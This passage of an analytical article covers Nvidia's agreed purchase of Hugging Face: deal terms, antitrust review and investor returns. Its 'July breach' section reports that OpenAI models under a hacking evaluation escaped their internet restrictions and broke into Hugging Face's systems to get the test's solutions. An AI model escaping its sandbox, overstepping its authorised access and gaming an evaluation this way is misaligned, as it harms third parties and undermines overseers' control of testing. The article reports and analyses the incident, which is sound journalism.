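In 2025 Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites. The investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and the founders reportedly wanted to keep the company independent. In September 2026, just after Delangue had agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia, reporters asked him about the 2025 offer. He would not confirm it and said coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality".

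Delangue said that Hugging Face had turned down many takeover offers over the years, but that "this summer the planets aligned". Forlini suggests this was because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had signed the July letter in support of open weights, and because a security breach the same month had made Hugging Face known well outside its industry.

### The July breach

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could hack. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and had given them no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. The commentary *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July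 and that the company shut them out on 13 July.

The models reached an internal database, several groups of servers, some of the company's code repositories and a large number of keys and passwords. They also gained permission to change some files. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model, dataset or software package. The only customer content it identified in the files they opened was in five datasets. In a report that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes, the company at first described these as solutions to the test. It later said only that their names and contents suggested a connection to the test. It found no bulk copying in the records it examined, but some data could still have left its systems.

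Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed keys, informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their own access keys. It made the breach public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. Its staff could not tell whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open one. They learned the answer from OpenAI, which published its account on 21 July. A closed model has an owner to hold responsible, as Artzi points out, but the victim may depend on that owner to notice and come forward.

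It is unclear how soon OpenAI noticed. The company wrote that its security team had found the unusual activity internally. But Reuters reported that OpenAI connected its models to the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Both could be true if the team saw the activity but did not yet know where it had led.

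OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", shut down the prototype and tightened its controls on testing. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also used OpenAI's announcement to argue that no company could solve AI safety by "working in secret".

His best evidence came from the investigation. Hugging Face first gave the records of more than 17,000 actions to Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because the records were full of attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the team did it without sending the stolen passwords in the records outside the company.

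Huang later cited the episode as proof that defenders need open models. It does show that a company should have a capable model it can run itself before an attack starts. It is weaker evidence that only open weights can meet the need, because a lab with closed models can also give vetted defenders a version that refuses fewer requests, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the breach. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

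### A shared hub as a target

Misusing an open-weight model requires no break-in, because its makers have given the weights away, and the harm depends on what the model can do. But a break-in at the Hub could cause harm even if every model there were harmless. If an attacker altered the stored copy of a language model that banks use to sort messages, every bank that downloaded it afterwards would get the altered version. The safetensors format would keep hidden code out of the file, but it would not stop someone from changing the weights.

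The owner of a model hub can do more about a break-in than a developer can about misuse of weights it has already released. Hugging Face could shut the intruders out and revoke the stolen keys, and it could have restored any altered files from clean copies. The damage from a break-in depends largely on how quickly the owner notices it.

The Hub is a single point of failure for open models, and closed laboratories use it too. Supporters of open weights had warned of the same risk in relying on a few closed models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Guarding a site that so many companies share is expensive, and Huang listed reliability and safety among the things Nvidia could improve as its owner.

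### The terms of the sale

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The price appears to be a joke, as it is 100,000 times 129303, the number computers use for the hugging-face emoji. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's shareholders, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares or similar awards goes to employees who stay, according to a Reuters report summarised by PYMNTS. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

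Huang said in Nvidia's announcement that Delangue had approached Nvidia. Salesforce had reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face first (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026). Some of the money from the sale will go to Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which bought shares in 2023. Those shares had let them slightly offset Nvidia's influence inside Hugging Face, which they can no longer do after the sale.

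Nvidia's sales explain the interest in open models that Artzi pointed out. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) cites portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek's estimate that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies. Several of the seven are designing their own chips. By contrast, companies that download a model from the Hub usually run it on Nvidia chips that they own or use through a cloud provider (Nolan, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, 2026). Nolan adds that Nvidia could use Hugging Face's hosting service to sell computing capacity it has paid for and does not need.

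### What Nvidia promised, and what it could still do

Huang pledged that Hugging Face would remain open to every model maker and keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, so developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips to build on the site or run models through it. The pledge rules out the most blatant abuses, such as closing the Hub to models tuned for AMD's hardware.

Nvidia could favour its own chips without breaking that promise. When a laboratory releases a new model, engineers have to add support for it to the Transformers library and make the model run well on each type of chip. If they finished the Nvidia version on the day of the release and the AMD version six weeks later, nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips, but a developer in a hurry would choose them. Hartford expects this kind of bias to come from "the dynamics of ownership" and not from a conspiracy.

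Whoever runs the Hub decides which models visitors see first, and Forlini notes that Nvidia could use this to promote its own. Nvidia says it is already the largest contributor to the Hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says Nvidia will also learn which models and datasets are gaining popularity weeks before the press does. That information would help it plan future chips and choose which companies to invest in.

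Nvidia has reasons to keep Hugging Face neutral. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, argues that neutrality keeps developers on the site, so an owner that destroyed it would damage its own purchase. The library's licence also lets competitors copy the code and maintain their own version. Copying the Hub would be much harder, because its value comes from its existing users. Developers would probably leave over open favouritism, but they might not notice a few weeks' delay in support for a competitor's chip.

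### The Justice Department's questions

On 28 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department and Nvidia declined to comment.

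The questions run alongside a wider investigation that began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, stakes in other companies and sales methods, including whether it offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that officials have also examined Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Users worried about access to that software too, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. Officials could ask how Nvidia has treated SchedMD's users since then, which would help them judge the new pledge.

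In a US merger review, officials who remain concerned after a first look can issue a "second request", a demand for internal documents that usually delays a deal by months. The department had not publicly issued one by 29 October, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. It had not sued to stop the purchase either. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without action. The department could also approve the purchase on conditions, which might make Huang's promises enforceable in court.

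### What Lux stands to receive

Lux's stake is undisclosed, but each 1% of Hugging Face that it holds at closing is worth about $119 million, before preferences and fees. A preference is an investor's right to get its money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. It matters most when a company sells for less than its investors paid, so it should change little here. Even if every investor could take its money back first and then share in the rest, those repayments would total roughly $400 million, the amount Hugging Face has raised, or about 3% of the payout. Fees matter more to Lux's limited partners, since venture firms typically keep about a fifth of a fund's profits.

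The Nvidia offer that Hugging Face reportedly refused in 2025 gives a rough upper limit on Lux's stake. The $500 million offer, at a $7 billion valuation, would have bought Nvidia about 7% of the company. Nvidia also had some of the 5.2% sold in the Series D, probably less than half because Salesforce led that round, so its total would have been below 10%. If that would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, Lux held no more than about 10%, worth at most about $1.2 billion. This estimate relies on a newspaper report that Delangue did not confirm, and Lux may have sold shares since then.

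The return on the Series C is easier to estimate. Lux bought shares in May 2022 at a valuation of $2 billion, and shareholders are to receive $11.9 billion, or 5.95 times as much. The Series D reduced earlier holders' stakes to 94.8% of their previous size, which lowers the multiple to about 5.6, so $10 million invested in the Series C would become about $56 million. This assumes that the $2 billion and $4.5 billion valuations were both post-money and that only the Series D diluted the shares. If neither valuation included the new cash, the multiple falls to about 5.4. Any shares issued to employees since 2022 would lower it further.

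A Series D investor would get about 2.6 times its money on the same basis. The Series A return was far higher, though its exact size isn't known outside the company. The rough range of $50 million to $150 million for the 2019 valuation would imply a return of roughly 70 to 210 times, before the unknown dilution from the Series B. Lux therefore earned much more per dollar on its early bet, made when the company had no revenue, than on its later one, though it may have invested more in the later round.

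Betaworks reportedly holds 5.5%, which would be worth about $650 million. Lux invested later and at higher prices, but it led two rounds and probably put in much more money, so it could plausibly hold a similar stake. These sums are still unrealized. If the Justice Department blocked the sale, Lux would keep its shares, and another buyer might not pay such a high multiple of revenue.

### Selling to the largest chipmaker

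Borthwick welcomed the sale in a long statement the day it was announced and named Wolfe among the early investors. Lux does not appear to have published a comparable statement, so its partners have not publicly explained how the sale fits their earlier arguments.

The sale fits awkwardly with Lux's earlier positions. Farshchi had warned Congress about concentrated computing power, and Wolfe had counted Hugging Face among his bets on AI that needs fewer large data centres. Nvidia is the dominant seller of the chips used in those data centres. Lux stands to profit from a deal that gives the industry's most powerful supplier control of the main site for sharing open models.

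Lux may have had little choice about the sale. An investor with one board seat and perhaps a tenth of the shares usually cannot stop a sale that the founders want. A venture fund also has to return money to its limited partners eventually, and Lux had held its first shares for almost seven years.

Borthwick argues that the sale will spread power more widely. Without a large company behind open models, he writes, two closed laboratories would dominate the industry. Delangue wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million in the next few years and thinks Nvidia will help him get there faster. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told Axios that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets" to expand. The company was not short of cash, but hosting and protecting files for 100 million people would cost far more than it had ever spent.

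Borthwick stands to gain from the sale, but part of his argument is convincing. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep open models free and plentiful, and it can afford to. That would weaken the closed laboratories' control over models, but it would not reduce the concentration of computing power that worried Farshchi. That concentration could get worse if the Hub steered developers towards Nvidia's chips.

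Wolfe's hope for AI that needs less computing is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's ownership. Nvidia sells small chips for robots and other devices, so it would welcome some of that work. But most of its money comes from data centres, and a method that let companies do the same work with a tenth of the chips would threaten those sales unless demand grew to match. Huang's pledge would still let researchers publish such a method on the Hub, but Nvidia would decide how much engineering time Hugging Face spent making it easy to use.
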